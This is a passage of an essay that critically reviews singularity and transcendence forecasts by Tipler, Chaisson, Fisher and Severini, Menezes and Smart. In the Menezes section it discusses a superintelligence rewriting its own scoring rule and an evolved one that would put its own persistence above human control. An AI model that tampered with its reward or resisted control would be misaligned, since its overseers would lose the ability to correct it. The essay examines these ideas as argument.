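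The most serious problem for Tipler's theory is the discovery, in 1998, that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Tipler concedes that his theory is false if this continues forever, but he predicts that our descendants will stop it. Hydrogen fusion releases only 0.7% of the fuel's mass as energy, so he expects them to learn to convert all of it, by reversing the process that created matter in the early universe. By his account, this conversion would also cancel the acceleration. But matter would have to be converted everywhere, and our descendants could never travel more than about 10 billion light years. Tipler concludes that other intelligent species must exist to do the work elsewhere. He has no evidence for the technology or the species, and predicts both because his theory requires them.

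If the universe never collapses, an endless mind looks unlikely. Vidal reports an argument by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman that no finite system can perform infinitely many computations with finite energy, since erasing information always uses energy. Tipler's limit of 10 billion light years would also prevent the whole universe from waking up in Kurzweil's sense. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to research on the distant future, notes that forecasts about intelligence, unlike those about stars, have no deep, predictive theory behind them.

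### One transition among many

Chaisson agrees that change has accelerated throughout the history of the universe, but doesn't think this acceleration is leading to a culmination. He measures complexity by the energy that flows through each kilogram of a system every second. These are some of his figures, converted to watts per kilogram.

| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| The Sun | 0.0002 |
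| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Daimler petrol engine, 1899 | 22 |
| Laptop computer | 28 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer, 1970s | 32 |
| Human society, on average | 50 |
| Boeing 747 | 2,700 |

The figures generally rise from stars to animals to machines, and Chaisson finds that they rise faster in each phase. He sees nothing on the curve that singles out the technological singularity. It would join a long series of transitions that includes the first stars, the origin of life, multicellular organisms and language, and he writes that the next leap need not be more important than those.

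This measure avoids the problem of choosing milestones, although Chaisson still has to choose which systems to plot, but it is a poor guide to minds. A petrol engine from 1899 ranks above the human brain, as does a person riding a bicycle, at 20 watts per kilogram. The laptop ranks slightly below the Cray-1, although it fits in a bag and, according to Chaisson, has nearly the same computing power. He warns that he is measuring complexity, "not necessarily" intelligence. His curve therefore cannot show that a superintelligence is coming, or that its arrival would be just another transition. A machine that could redesign itself might be enormously important even if it used energy at an ordinary rate.

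He suggests that people and machines may coexist, as plants and animals do. But he also says evolution has "few winners and mostly losers", so the evolutionary record could also support the expectation that one side will lose out. In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014), he adds that energy flow already seems to be levelling off in engines, in aircraft and perhaps in society.

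### Is history heading somewhere?

Chaisson sees no purpose in the growth of complexity, though he admits he cannot prove there is none. Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think many forecasts of AI assume there is one. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), they object to teleology, the view that a process is directed toward an end. They point out that Kurzweil calls the spread of order the "purpose" of technological change and the Singularity our "destiny". In a documentary, he answered "Not yet" when asked whether God exists.

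Fisher and Severini argue that people who think an AI-driven transformation is inevitable have influenced those who think it likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, rejected Kurzweil's reasoning and relied on surveys of experts instead. But about 68% of the people surveyed came from conferences run by the surveys' creators, and many of them may already have shared Kurzweil's outlook. Other writers drop the idea of a cosmic purpose but describe technology itself as a force with its own fate.

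An advocate can reply that a process may have a direction without having a purpose, as a river does when it runs to the sea. If feedback makes machines more capable, it will do so whether or not anyone calls the result destiny. A forecast also isn't false because it resembles religion. Fisher and Severini accept part of this, since they say that the case for a transformation is difficult to make but not impossible, especially in its weaker form. Their criticism weakens the idea of transcendence as an ultimate end, which is entirely a claim about purpose, much more than it weakens the forecast of a superintelligence.

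Tipler openly defends teleology. The equations of quantum mechanics work both forward and backward in time, so the future determines the past as fully as the past determines the future. He concludes that physics has reintroduced purpose. But a physicist can also calculate how a stone was thrown from where it landed, and this does not make the landing place the stone's goal.

Believing that an outcome is inevitable can still help bring it about. Fisher and Severini note that companies and governments have a strong reason to race to build a transformative AI first if they are sure someone will build one. Such a race would be evidence that people believed in the outcome, but not that the universe was heading toward it.

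### A superintelligence that does nothing

Menezes raises a different objection, that a superintelligence might lose any reason to act. He treats intelligence as the ability to maximise a score, and his example is a puzzle with eight numbered tiles in a grid of nine squares. The machine gets 100 points for putting the tiles in order and loses one for each move. If it can also rewrite its scoring rule, it makes every position worth an infinite amount and never needs to move a tile again.

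Menezes thinks that every designed superintelligence would eventually rewrite its own score and stop acting. An evolved one would not, because machines that stopped acting would die out and only those that kept themselves going would remain. He argues that people could not control an evolved superintelligence, since it would put its own persistence above everything else. Safeguards might even make a designed machine more dangerous, because if they kept it from rewriting its score for long enough, it might start an evolutionary process first.

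The weak point is the machine's reason for changing the rule. Suppose the machine scores each possible action by its current rule. Rewriting the rule would earn a negative score because it would leave the tiles out of order, while solving the puzzle would earn 98. Only a machine that aimed for a high score, whatever the score measured, would make the change. Some machines might be like that, but Menezes has not shown that all of them must be. He also allows that conscious beings may not simply maximise a score, in which case his argument might not apply to them.

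If he were right, the argument from accelerating evolution would gain some support, because only evolution could produce a superintelligence that stayed active. But evolution would have selected that superintelligence for its ability to survive, and nothing in the process would have made it wise or kind.

### Does more complex mean better?

People who look forward to a transcendent mind usually expect it to be morally better than we are as well as more capable. Smart defends this view in an essay on advanced intelligence, where he says he believes that networks of people and machines become more ethical and empathetic as they grow more complex, because ethics and empathy hold them together. He cites the psychologist Steven Pinker and the historian Rutger Bregman, who argue that people have become more restrained over history. He also compares civilisations to organisms, which become more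 stable and predictable as they mature. Smart acknowledges that there is little science to prove or disprove his belief.

A reader named Alex answered that this might be survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by those that lasted. Analysts in the Second World War realised that bombers needed more armour where the returning planes had no holes, because planes hit in those places had not come back. Similarly, adults look stable partly because embryos with serious defects died early. Smart replied that an organism's chances of survival really do improve as it matures. That may be true, but it doesn't show that stable things are good, since a dictatorship can be stable and a cruel person can be predictable.

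Alex also pointed to the fall of Rome, after which trade and travel became harder for centuries. Smart replied that the network kept advancing, as monks spread useful techniques and water wheels appeared across Europe. He makes a similar point about mass extinctions, which killed most species but destroyed little of life's genetic diversity. These examples weaken his argument, because if a network can flourish while most of its members perish, its success doesn't ensure that any particular member, including humanity, will survive.

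Selection favours whatever persists, which is a general problem for Smart's idea. Cooperation often persists, and this is the best reason to take the idea seriously, but the cooperation among a tiger's cells doesn't protect the deer it hunts. Parasites also persist, as do companies that make money by harming their customers. Empathy toward people would spread among machines only if it helped the machines last, or if their designers built it in and it survived later changes. Pinker's and Bregman's evidence comes from humans, who depend on each other and can be hurt by each other, and a superintelligence might not depend on people or be vulnerable to them.

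Even Chaisson, who denies that evolution progresses toward a goal, takes a similar step. He asks whether people should halt the growth of machines and concludes from his rising curves of energy use that "we should not and could not". The curves might support "could not" if nothing can stop the rise, but a trend in energy use does not show what is worth having, so it cannot support "should not".

Some people have acted on the belief that advanced minds are good. From 1999, the Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev sent greetings to nearby stars from a radio telescope in Ukraine, without asking permission or consulting many others. According to Smart, he expected anyone able to receive them to be more ethical than us. The writer David Brin wanted an international debate before anyone sent such messages, which is the safer policy if technical ability does not guarantee kindness.
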